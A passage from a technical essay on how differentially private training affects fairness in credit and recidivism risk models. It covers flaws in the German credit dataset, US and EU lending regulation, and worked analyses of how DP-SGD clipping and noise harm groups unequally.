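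Differences between groups also look larger than they are. If 4 per cent of loans went bad in one group and 6 per cent in another, the file would show base rates of about 25 and 34 per cent. Studies that use the file to draw conclusions about lending should therefore report error rates separately for good and bad loans, and treat accuracy and calibration as properties of the sample.

### The column that does not record sex

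The file has a single column for sex and marital status combined. The statistician Ulrike Grömping corrected the labels of this column and several others in a 2019 report, *South German Credit Data*. The corrected version draws on a copy of the data from the University of Munich and on other German-language sources. The table compares the corrected version with the code list that the UCI Machine Learning Repository had long distributed.

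| Code | Original label | Corrected label | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men | 50 |
| 2 | Divorced, separated or married women | Single men, and women who are not single | 310 |
| 3 | Single men | Married or widowed men | 548 |
| 4 | Married or widowed men | Single women | 92 |

The 310 people with code 2 include an unknown number of single men, and the other 690 include 92 single women, but researchers who follow the original list treat the 310 as the women and the 690 as the men. Recoding cannot recover the borrowers' sex, and the file could contain anywhere from 92 to 402 women. Even that range ignores widows, whom the code table does not place in any female category.

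The error does more than add a little uncertainty. Let w and v be a model's error rates for women and men, m the share of men among the supposed women, and k the share of women among the supposed men. If error rates do not depend on marital status, then

measured gap = (1 − m − k)(w − v).

Here k is 92/690, or 0.13, and m is unknown. If half of the supposed women are men, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 3.7 points. If 80 per cent are, it shows up as less than one point, and above 87 per cent it changes sign. The same factor shrinks any difference in how much accuracy men and women lose to privacy noise, so a finding that noise treats the sexes alike on this file is weak evidence. If error rates do vary with marital status, as they may well do, the measured gap mixes the two characteristics and has no clear meaning. (Randomised response on this column adds deliberate errors to the accidental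 ones.)

The old labels are still in use. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, study how much rejected applicants would have to change to get a loan, and whether that burden differs between groups. For the German file, they compare a privileged group labelled "Male Single" with an unprivileged group labelled "Female / Non-Single". If the first group is code 3, as its label implies, it consists of married and widowed men, and every single man in the file is in the second group. Their logistic regression approves the two groups at nearly the same rate, with a ratio of 0.97, but this is not evidence that it treats women and men equally. The numbers are also very small, with only 14 people in one group and 22 in the other rejected in the test data.

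Age is a safer choice of protected attribute because the file gives it in years. Foreign-worker status is of little use because only 37 of the 1,000 borrowers are foreign workers under the corrected coding.

### The alternatives

Several larger datasets are available, but each lacks something that a fairness test needs.

| Dataset | Rows | Date | Outcome | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
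| German credit | 1,000 | 1973–1975 | Borrower broke the contract | Age, foreign-worker status |
| Taiwan card default | 30,000 | 2005 | Missed the next month's payment | Sex, age, marital status |
| FICO HELOC | 10,459 | Released 2018 | 90 days overdue within two years | None |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | Released 2011 | 90 days overdue within two years | Age |
| US mortgage disclosure data | Millions a year | Updated yearly | Lender's decision | Race, ethnicity, sex, age |
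| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | 1994 | Income above $50,000 | Race, sex, age |

The Taiwan file is the most straightforward replacement for the German file when testing fairness by sex. It has 30 times as many people, a usable sex column and a repayment outcome. But it covers only people who already had a credit card, in one country two decades ago, and it does not record race.

FICO, the US credit-score company, released its file of home-equity credit lines for a competition on explaining models. The file has no demographic columns, so Cavus and Yardimci compare people whose oldest account goes back at least 180 months with people whose history is shorter. Length of credit history is related to age, but it is also a legitimate sign of creditworthiness, so a gap between the two groups is not obviously unfair. In their results, logistic regression gives the positive prediction, which they treat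 as favourable, to people with short histories 1.78 times as often as to people with long ones. One would expect a credit model to favour people with long histories, so the labels may be the wrong way round.

Give Me Some Credit is large, but only about 7 per cent of its borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, so a model with a cutoff of 0.50 approves almost everybody. In the same paper, the ratio between younger and older borrowers' approval rates is 0.96 to 1.00 for all three types of model before any fairness correction. As with the COMPAS file, a private model could look fair on this data even after noise had made it nearly useless.

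US mortgage data are the only ones in the table that record race alongside real lending. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most lenders report their applications, and the government publishes a version of the records every year. But the outcome is whether the lender approved the loan, and the data do not record whether borrowers repaid. A model trained on this outcome learns to imitate loan officers, much as a model trained on COMPAS scores learns to imitate COMPAS. Researchers can use it to test whether noise changes approval rates by race, but not to find out how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

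The public mortgage file also leaves out credit scores. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022), Datta, Nissani and colleagues attribute this to the fear that someone could re-identify applicants, and argue that the omission helps discrimination persist. The omission is a much cruder privacy measure than differential privacy, and it has already made fairness harder to check. Without the scores, an outsider who finds that lenders reject Black applicants more often has trouble ruling out differences in credit history as the reason.

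Papers on credit often add the Adult dataset, which contains no loans. Its task is to predict from census answers whether someone earned more than $50,000. Cavus and Yardimci include it in a set of benchmarks that they describe as covering consumer lending, credit scoring and capacity to pay. Income affects capacity to pay, but it does not determine who repays a loan. Researchers can use Adult to test a training method on a larger dataset, but the results should not count as evidence about lending.

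### Why lenders rarely know their borrowers' race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred US lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it was extended to race and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, generally bars lenders from collecting demographic information in connection with a loan, as Datta and colleagues note. This makes it harder to use race in a decision, but also harder to find out whether decisions differ by race. A bank that trained a differentially private model on its car loans could not directly calculate the accuracy gap between Black and white borrowers, because it would have no record of their race.

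Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders may also collect the information for a self-test, a study of their own compliance. In 2010 Congress ordered separate data collection for small-business loans, but lenders need not comply until 1 January 2028 under the latest rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. None of these collections will produce a public file of credit-card or car loans with both race and repayment.

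Lenders can instead estimate race from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates can shrink measured gaps, as the miscoded column in the German credit data does, and the errors may also differ between groups.

Regulation B also limits a model's inputs. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, provided it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them, but may not use any other protected characteristic. A US lender therefore could not deploy a model that uses the German file's personal-status column, although many experiments include it. Scoring systems that use age must also be revalidated on the lender's own data, so good results on a public benchmark are not enough.

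### The removal of disparate-impact liability

Until July 2026 Regulation B also covered unintended harm. Its "effects test", usually called disparate impact, applied to neutral practices that hurt a protected group disproportionately. Such a practice could be unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. The test could plausibly have applied to privacy noise, which the algorithm adds without regard to race. A lender whose differentially private model harmed Black applicants more might have had to explain why a larger ε, or another method of protecting the data, would not have met its needs as well.

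The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the test. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for it. A neutral criterion violates the regulation only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. Unintended differences in accuracy loss between groups would not be a violation.

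The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other characteristics without mentioning effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act partly because that law's wording refers to the consequences of actions. The agency also worries that the effects test encourages lenders to consider race to avoid liability.

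The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, disputes this reading in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It points out that the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in an employment case, *Griggs*, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the credit law. A 1976 Senate report does say that courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB acknowledges this history but gives it less weight than the law's text. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

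The rule does not end disparate-impact claims over credit. The Fair Housing Act still allows them for mortgages and other loans secured on a home, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims. Some state laws also allow them for cards, car loans and personal loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may be unlawful there. Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the federal credit law. The legal risk from unequal accuracy loss therefore depends on the type of loan and the state, and a national lender still has reason to measure that loss.

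Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, DC, arguing among other things that the CFPB exceeded its authority and did not respond adequately to comments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for NCLC, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the litigation as ongoing that day, and no ruling on the rule's validity had been reported by early December. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact. Since the 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, so a judge could still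 accept a disparate-impact claim while the rule stands.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027.

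The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups or require differential privacy. It does address missing group labels, by letting providers process data on racial or ethnic origin, which EU law specially protects, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only under strict safeguards, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. To justify using real records, a provider would therefore need to know how well synthetic ones reproduce the gaps between groups.

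## Training a model privately and why groups can lose unequally

Two methods of private training matter most for risk scores. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) adds noise at every step of training and works for almost any model, including neural networks. Output perturbation trains an ordinary model first and then adds noise once, to the finished weights. Since 2019 researchers have proposed several explanations of why either method can reduce accuracy more for one group than for another, and these explanations do not always predict that the same group will lose more.

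### DP-SGD step by step

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights on age and prior arrests in a logistic regression. One person's gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on that person's record would rise if the parameter increased. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a random batch of people and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced the private version, which repeats five steps.

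1. Draw a random batch, including each of the n people with probability q, so that the batch has about b = qn members.
2. Compute each member's gradient g separately.
3. Multiply g by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C is the clipping limit. Gradients longer than C shrink to length C, and the rest stay as they are.
4. Add up the results, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by b.
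5. Multiply this noisy average by the learning rate η and subtract it from the parameters.

The guarantee depends on the clipping in step 3. Without it, a single gradient could be arbitrarily long, and no fixed amount of noise would hide the presence of the person it came from. After clipping, one person changes the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C is enough. Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but there it is usually enough to clip their average, which would not limit any one person's contribution.

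Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and a calculation called an accountant tracks the total. After T steps, ε is roughly proportional to q√T/σ.

| Setting | Effect on the model of raising it | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping limit C | Distorts long gradients less, but adds more noise | None, because the noise grows with the limit |
| Noise level σ | Makes each update less accurate | Lowers ε |
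| Batch size b | Spreads the noise over more people | Raises ε |
| Number of steps T | Gives the model longer to learn | Raises ε |

These trade-offs are worse for small datasets. Suppose an analyst uses batches of 256 and goes through the data 20 times. Then q√T equals √(20 × 256/n), which is 1.1 for 4,320 COMPAS training records and 2.5 for 800 German credit training records. The German credit model therefore needs about 2.3 times as much noise in each step for the same ε.

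*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DP-SGD as highly sensitive to these settings and to the learning rate. Tuning them can involve many trials, and Demelius and colleagues tried 384 combinations on each of their smaller tabular datasets. Every trial on the confidential records reveals a little more about them, so a study that tunes this way and reports only the ε of the final run understates the privacy loss.

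### Output perturbation and the length of the noise

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out output perturbation for logistic regression. The analyst finds the weights w that minimise

average loss + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where λ is the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. If every person's list of features has length at most 1, replacing one person's record moves the best weights by at most 2/(nλ). The method hides this movement by adding a noise vector that points in a random direction and has a random length with mean

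2d/(nλε),

where d is the number of features. More people make each one matter less, so the noise shrinks with n. It grows with d because the noise has to cover a possible movement in every direction, and each feature adds one. The next table uses ε = 1 and λ = 0.01.

| Training data | n | d | Mean length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 800 | 50 | 12.5 |
| COMPAS, few features | 4,320 | 5 | 0.23 |
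| COMPAS, with a column for each of many charges | 4,320 | 200 | 9.3 |
| Taiwan card default | 24,000 | 50 | 0.42 |

The German file has only 20 predictors, but most are categories, and giving each category its own column produces about 50.

The noise for German credit is usually longer than the longest weights that any dataset could produce. A model with all weights at zero has an average loss of 0.69, so the penalty on the best weights cannot exceed 0.69. With λ = 0.01, that limits their length to 11.8.

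The noise also changes individual predictions. For a borrower whose feature vector has length 1, it shifts the log-odds of default by about 1.8 in a typical run, so a predicted probability of 0.30 could become 0.07 or 0.72. For a defendant in the five-feature COMPAS model, the typical shift is 0.11, which turns 0.45 into 0.42 or 0.48. Whether private training is usable therefore depends largely on sample size and feature count. If a German credit model at ε = 1 shows no gap between groups, the most likely reason is that it predicts almost at random for everyone.

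An analyst can cut the noise for the German data to 1.25 by raising λ to 0.1, but this also limits the true weights to a length of 3.7. Chaudhuri and colleagues also proposed adding the noise to the function before minimising it, which generally gave more accurate models in their experiments. Their guarantee covers replacing a record, so ε = 1 is stronger here than under the add-or-remove definition that most work on DP-SGD uses.

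### What clipping does to a small group

DP-SGD changes what the model learns from each person during training, whereas output perturbation leaves training unchanged. Suppose a model has one parameter, the clipping limit is 1, and a batch contains 100 people, of whom 90 have a gradient of +0.5 and 10 have a gradient of −4.

| | Sum for the ninety | Sum for the ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | +45 | −40 | +0.05 |
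| After clipping | +45 | −10 | +0.35 |

Before clipping, the two groups' gradients nearly cancel, so the parameter hardly moves. Clipping removes most of the ten's influence on the average, so the parameter moves seven times as far, in the direction that lowers the loss of the ninety and raises the loss of the ten. If the ten each had a gradient of −5, the average before clipping would be −0.05, and clipping would reverse the direction of the update.

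A clipping limit of 4 would restore the true average but quadruple the noise. With σ = 1, the standard deviation of the noise in the average would rise from 0.01 at a limit of 1 to 0.04, which is nearly as large as the update itself. Noise partly cancels over many steps because its direction changes at each one, while the error from clipping stays in the same direction for as long as the same people have long gradients.

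### Group size, the first explanation

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, gave the first account of these unequal losses, using images and text. They trained a model to classify the gender of faces on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. They also trained models to classify the sentiment of tweets, 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private models were almost perfect on the Standard American English tweets, but their accuracy fell much further on the African-American English tweets than the ordinary model's did.

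In their most informative experiment, they cut the training images of the handwritten digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. The ordinary model recognised 97 per cent of the 8s and 99 per cent of the 2s. With either clipping or noise alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93 per cent. With both, at ε = 6.23, it fell to 77 per cent, while accuracy on the 2s fell only to 98 per cent.

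In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, a random batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s. The model still recognised 8s poorly, so their gradients were large, and it could not improve without those large gradients. Noise alone did limited damage because the gradients were much larger than the noise. With clipping alone, the gradients could still adjust parts of the model that the other digits did not use. With both, clipping reduced the gradients to about the size of the noise, which then obscured them. Larger batches narrowed the gap between the 8s and the other digits but weakened the privacy guarantee. Longer training did not narrow the gap.

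Even in these experiments, group size did not explain all the differences between groups. Reptiles were relatively rare in a set of wildlife photographs, but the private model recognised them well. A private model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts did much better than the ordinary one for people with very small vocabularies, because it tended to predict the most common words.

The digit result also applies imperfectly to risk scores. In the digit task, the small group is itself a class the model has to predict, and the model can learn what an 8 looks like only from pictures of 8s. Black and white defendants share the same two outcomes, so a model can learn about one group from the other to the extent that the same features predict rearrest in both. If group size did determine which group lost more on COMPAS, white defendants would lose more than Black defendants because they are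 the smaller group.

### Long gradients in large groups

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) repeated the digit experiment and then tested two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, where the larger group did worse. Men make up two thirds of the Adult data and half of the Dutch data.

| Accuracy | Men, ordinary | Men, private | Women, ordinary | Women, private |
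|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ε = 3.1 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| Dutch census, ε = 2.66 | 80.1% | 64.8% | 77.4% | 72.8% |

Men lost more accuracy in both datasets. The Dutch result also contradicts another pattern Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported, that groups with lower accuracy to begin with lose the most. Like the rare 8s, the men had longer gradients during private training.

Xu and colleagues explain this with a bound on the error in a group's average gradient in a single step. If group k has bₖ members in the batch, and the step has a privacy budget of ε, the expected error is at most

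C/(bₖε) + the group's average of max(0, ‖g‖ − C).

The first part comes from noise and the second from clipping. The analysis is for Laplace noise, which is simpler to analyse than the normal noise of DP-SGD. In the example above, with ε = 1 for the step, the ten people have a noise error of 0.1 and a clipping error of 3, while the ninety have a noise error of 0.01 and no clipping error. Group size appears directly only in the noise part, but it can affect the clipping part indirectly, because a model tends to learn a small group slowly and that group's gradients stay long.

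The Adult result may have a simpler cause as well. About 31 per cent of the men in the data and 11 per cent of the women earn more than $50,000. A model that predicted the lower income for everyone would be right for about 69 per cent of the men and 89 per cent of the women, almost exactly the accuracy of the private model. The private model seems to have predicted the lower income for nearly everyone, and men lost more accuracy because more of them have high incomes. Long gradients may explain why training failed, but the size of the gap in accuracy loss would then reflect the different shares of men and women with high incomes.

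In logistic regression, a person with features x, outcome y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p has the gradient (p − y)x, whose length is |p − y|·‖x‖. If the feature vector has length at most 1, so does the gradient, and a clipping limit of 1 changes no gradient. Any unequal loss must then come from the noise or from other training settings. With raw features, such as age in years, the same limit would shorten almost every gradient, and the people with the largest feature values would lose the most influence.

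### Clipping and curvature

In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021) separated the two sources of harm. They approximated how much more loss group a has after one private step than after one ordinary step. Write gₐ for the group's average gradient, g and ḡ for everyone's average before and after clipping, and g_B and ḡ_B for the same averages over one batch. The excess loss is about

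η⟨gₐ, g − ḡ⟩ + (η²/2)(E[ḡ_BᵀHₐḡ_B] − E[g_BᵀHₐg_B]) + (η²/2)·s²·Tr(Hₐ).

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The matrix Hₐ contains the second derivatives of the group's loss, which describe its curvature. The trace Tr(Hₐ) is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the update is s = σC/b.

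The first two terms come from clipping and disappear if nobody's gradient exceeds the limit. In the one-parameter example, the first term is η × (−4) × (0.05 − 0.35), or 1.2η, for the ten. For the ninety it is −0.15η, so clipping helps them.

The last term comes from noise, and it is positive even though the noise averages zero. When a loss curves upwards, a shift in one direction raises it more than an equal shift in the other direction lowers it. The same noise therefore increases the average loss more for groups whose losses curve more sharply.

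For logistic regression, one person's contribution to the trace is p(1 − p)‖x‖². The noise therefore does the most damage to people whose predicted probability p is near 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain, and to people with long feature vectors x. The 300 invented defendants from the start all have a predicted probability of 0.60 or 0.20. If their feature vectors have length 1, the average contribution is 0.208 in group A and 0.184 in group B, so group A loses slightly more per person, although it is twice as large.

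Tran and colleagues derived a similar formula for output perturbation, in which a group's excess loss is half the noise variance per coordinate times Tr(Hₐ). With the noise for the five-feature COMPAS model, the excess loss is about 0.0013 for group A and 0.0012 for group B. A coin-flip prediction has a loss of 0.69, so no realistic test would detect the difference. With the German credit noise, the values are roughly 0.33 and 0.29, but the approximation is poor for noise that large.

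In COMPAS, curvature and group size have opposite effects on the gap between Black and white defendants. If every prediction equalled the group's base rate in the corrected file, the curvature p(1 − p) would be 0.245 for Black defendants and 0.21 for white defendants. The noise would then increase the loss slightly more for Black defendants, provided both groups' features had similar lengths.

For squared loss, the trace depends only on the lengths of the feature vectors, so rescaling the vectors separately for each group would equalise the harm from output perturbation. But each prediction would then require the person's group, and Regulation B prohibits using race or sex this way in US lending.

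Experiments by Tran and colleagues found that a group's share of the data mattered less than its gradients and curvature. Fioretto and colleagues likewise say the common belief that unbalanced data cause the problem is often incorrect. The theory's split holds only for one step at a time, and its analysis of which group suffers more from clipping assumes a convex loss, which has a single lowest region. Logistic regression meets this assumption but neural networks do not, although experiments with small networks showed similar patterns.

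Their condition for clipping to hurt group a more than group b is also very strict. If pₐ and p_b are the groups' shares of the data, it requires

‖gₐ‖(pₐ − pₐ²/2) ≥ 2.5C + ‖g_b‖(1 + p_b + p_b²/2).

Clipping plainly hurts the ten people in the example more, but they do not meet the condition, because its left side is 0.38 and its right side is 3.65. Their gradients would need a length of about 38 to meet it. An auditor can therefore use the condition to confirm a problem but not to rule one out.

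### A change of direction

In a model with two or more parameters, clipping can change the direction of the average gradient as well as its length. An analyst can correct the length by changing the learning rate, but not the direction. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022) consider the change in direction the most important effect.

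Suppose ninety people have the gradient (0.5, 0) and ten have (0, 4), and the clipping limit is again 1. The average gradient is (0.45, 0.40) before clipping and (0.45, 0.10) after it. Clipping therefore turns the update by 29 degrees, away from the direction that would help the ten. An ordinary step would reduce their loss by about 1.6η, but the clipped step reduces it by only 0.4η. Of the 1.2η difference, 0.38η comes from the shorter update and 0.82η from the change of direction. The ninety see the same reduction in loss as before, because clipping doesn't change the first coordinate of the average.

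Esipova and colleagues tested the idea on a set of handwritten digits with few 8s. They trained one model with only the errors that clipping causes in the length of the gradients, and another with only the errors in their direction. They added no noise to either. The model with length errors recognised 93.5 per cent of the 8s, and the model with direction errors recognised 84.1 per cent. For the 2s, the figures were 99.0 and 96.8 per cent.

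This is good evidence that direction matters more than length, but weaker evidence that it matters more than noise, because the experiment added no noise. Esipova and colleagues argue that noise errors tend to cancel over training, which is true of the parameters on average. But each model is trained only once, for a finite number of steps, and the curvature term shows that the leftover noise raises the loss. On a dataset as small as German credit, noise could easily matter more than direction.

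Their remedy multiplies every gradient in the batch by the same factor, C/Z, where Z should be at least as large as the longest gradient. With Z = 4, the update in the example becomes (0.11, 0.10), which points in the right direction but is a quarter of the length, while the noise stays the same. An adaptive version, which adjusts Z during training, raised the private model's accuracy on the 8s from 26 to 66 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without privacy. It needs no group labels, which helps lenders who cannot collect them. But Demelius and colleagues, whose tests included COMPAS, found that its benefits depend on the training settings.

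The digit experiments show that settings matter a lot even for plain DP-SGD. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, Xu and colleagues, and Esipova and colleagues all trained models on data with few 8s, with ε near 6. Their private models recognised 77, 25 and 26 per cent of 8s respectively. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the learning rate that worked best for their private model, 0.05, whereas Xu and colleagues used 0.01 with a network of the same size. At least part of Xu and colleagues' larger loss in accuracy may therefore reflect slow training rather than an unavoidable effect of privacy.

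Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, bring most of these causes into one formula for a simple neural network, without assuming a convex loss. The privacy part of their upper bound on a group's loss is inversely proportional to three quantities:

- the group's share of the data
- the clipping limit relative to the scale of the group's data
- the strength of the pattern that identifies the group's outcome, relative to the noise

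Halving any of them, with the others fixed, doubles this part of the bound. Group size and gradient size can therefore both matter, and which matters more depends on the data. For a fixed privacy budget, this part also grows with the square root of the number of steps, so training for longer can eventually do harm. The proof assumes artificial data in which each group has its own pattern. In risk-score data, the same few features, such as age and prior arrests, predict the outcome in every group.

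### How far noise can move a fairness measure

All these accounts concern loss or accuracy. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) instead bounds how much private training can change fairness measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds. The bound holds because a private model is probably close to the ordinary one when the training set is large, and two models that are close make the same prediction for anyone whose case is not near the cutoff.

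For output perturbation with normal noise, a group's fairness level changes with probability 1 − ζ by at most

χLΛ√(32p·log(1.25/δ)·log(2/ζ))/(μnε).

In this formula, p is the number of parameters, and χ is large when many people in the group are near the cutoff. The constant L limits how fast a prediction's margin changes with the parameters. The proof requires the loss to be Lipschitz (it changes at a rate of at most Λ) and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least μ everywhere). Regularised logistic regression meets these conditions if the feature vectors have limited length, but neural networks do not. The bound for DP-SGD has the same main terms, so in both cases the possible change shrinks in proportion to √p/n.

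Mangold and colleagues calculated the bound for two large datasets at ε = 1, so that it holds with 99 per cent probability. For equalized odds, it was 0.0975 with 182,339 training records about face images and 0.0026 with 1,498,050 US census records. Rescaling both values in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training records, gives a rough idea of the bound for datasets of other sizes.

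| Training records | Based on the face data | Based on the census data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 3.9 |
| 4,320 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 0.004 |

A difference between two rates cannot exceed 1, so with a thousand records the bound does not limit the change. It is barely more useful for a training set the size of COMPAS. With a million records, the bound is between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points. Mangold and colleagues found meaningful guarantees at ε = 1 only with about 100,000 records or more. They compare each group with the whole population, so the gap between two groups could change by up to about twice the bound.

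The figures for a million records also depend on strong regularisation. The experiments used μ = 1, while the worked example of output perturbation used λ = 0.01. Because the formula divides by μ, setting it to 0.01 would make the bound up to 100 times as wide, though larger margins between predictions and the cutoff would partly offset this.

When Mangold and colleagues trained 100 private models for each setting, fairness varied much less than the bound allowed, so a wide bound does not mean that the harm is large. Noise may also narrow a gap between groups rather than widen it. An agency with a million records and a heavily regularised model could use the bound as a guarantee, but anyone working with COMPAS or German credit has to measure the change in fairness directly.

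## What noise does to each fairness measure and how precisely it can be measured

Directly measuring how noise changes fairness gaps has two problems. Noise shrinks most gaps by making predictions more random, which benefits nobody. The test sets available from COMPAS and German credit are also often too small to show whether a gap has changed. An analyst can estimate the size of both problems before training a model.

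### Replacing predictions with coin flips

Suppose noise replaces a random share q of a model's predictions with fair coin flips and leaves the rest alone. If the model used to flag a share R of a group, it now flags

(1 − q)R + q/2.

The q/2 term is the same for both groups and cancels when we subtract one group's share from the other's. The demographic parity gap is therefore multiplied by 1 − q. True and false positive rates follow the same formula, because each is the share flagged among group members with a given actual outcome, and the equalized odds gap shrinks by the same factor. A coin flip is right half the time whatever the outcome, so an accuracy of a becomes (1 − q)a + q/2, and the accuracy gap is also multiplied by 1 − q.

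The predictive parity gap behaves differently. Let PPV again be the share of positive predictions that prove correct, and p the group's base rate. The model's surviving positive predictions make up (1 − q)R of the group and are correct as often as before. The coin flips add another q/2, but these are correct only with probability p, because they land on people at random. The new value is

[(1 − q)R × PPV + (q/2) × p] / [(1 − q)R + q/2],

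which is a weighted average of the old value and the base rate. As q rises, each group's value moves towards its base rate, and the gap moves towards the difference between the base rates.

The next table applies these formulas to rounded figures for the COMPAS score in the published file. The base rates are 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, the true positive rates 72 and 52 per cent, and the false positive rates 45 and 24 per cent.

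| | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black defendants | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy, white defendants | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

At q = 0.5, three of the four gaps halve, but predictions get worse for both groups. The false positive rate rises from 0.45 to 0.475 for Black defendants and from 0.24 to 0.37 for white defendants. This gap narrows because the model wrongly flags many more white defendants.

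This noise, though evenly spread, lowers the groups' accuracy by different amounts. A group with accuracy a loses q(a − 0.5), so the more accurate group always loses more. At q = 0.5, accuracy falls by 8.3 percentage points for white defendants and 6.8 for Black defendants.

### A model that always answers "no"

Heavy noise can also push a model towards predicting the same outcome for everyone, usually the more common one. If the model predicts "no rearrest" for everyone, both groups have a true positive rate and a false positive rate of zero, so the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps are also zero. Predictive parity is undefined because there are no positive predictions. The model is right about everyone with no new arrest, who make up 49 per cent of the Black defendants and 61 per cent of the white defendants. Its accuracy gap therefore equals the difference in base rates, 0.12,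 which is four times the gap of the original score.

One formula covers both kinds of failure. Suppose the replaced predictions are "yes" with probability r, and write Δa and Δp for the differences between the groups in accuracy and base rate. The new difference in accuracy is

(1 − q)Δa + q(2r − 1)Δp.

With a fair coin, r is 0.5 and the second term disappears. When every replacement is a "no", r is 0 and the second term grows with q. Replacing half of the COMPAS predictions with "no" raises the accuracy gap from 0.03 to 0.07, while the demographic parity gap halves as before. The predictive parity gap stays at 0.04, since the replacements add no positive predictions.

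Demelius and colleagues found that COMPAS models predicted "no" more often when they were trained with settings that suited training without differential privacy. Naidu likewise attributes a narrower demographic parity gap at ε = 0.1 to noise that pushes the groups' rates closer together. A smaller gap is therefore evidence of fairness only if the study also reports accuracy, preferably for each group.

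The same pattern appears in models trained without differential privacy. Chen et al. (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 bias mitigation methods on data that included COMPAS and German credit. The methods significantly reduced the demographic parity gap in 59 per cent of cases, but the accuracy gap in only 24 per cent. The method that ranked best on the demographic parity gap ranked worst on the accuracy gap and reduced predictive performance most often. This combination would occur if models drifted towards giving everyone the same prediction, though the study does not establish that as the cause.

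### Why some predictions change more easily

Real noise mostly changes predictions with a small margin (those close to the cutoff), and the bound of Mangold and colleagues relies on this. Output perturbation shifts a person's log-odds z by a roughly normal amount with standard deviation s. With a cutoff of 0.50, the prediction changes with probability Φ(−|z|/s), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The equivalent q is twice this probability, because a fair coin changes half of the predictions it replaces.

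| Model, ε = 1 | Predicted probability | Chance that noise changes the prediction | Equivalent q |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, s = 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| German credit, s = 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| COMPAS with five features, s = 0.11 | 0.30 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
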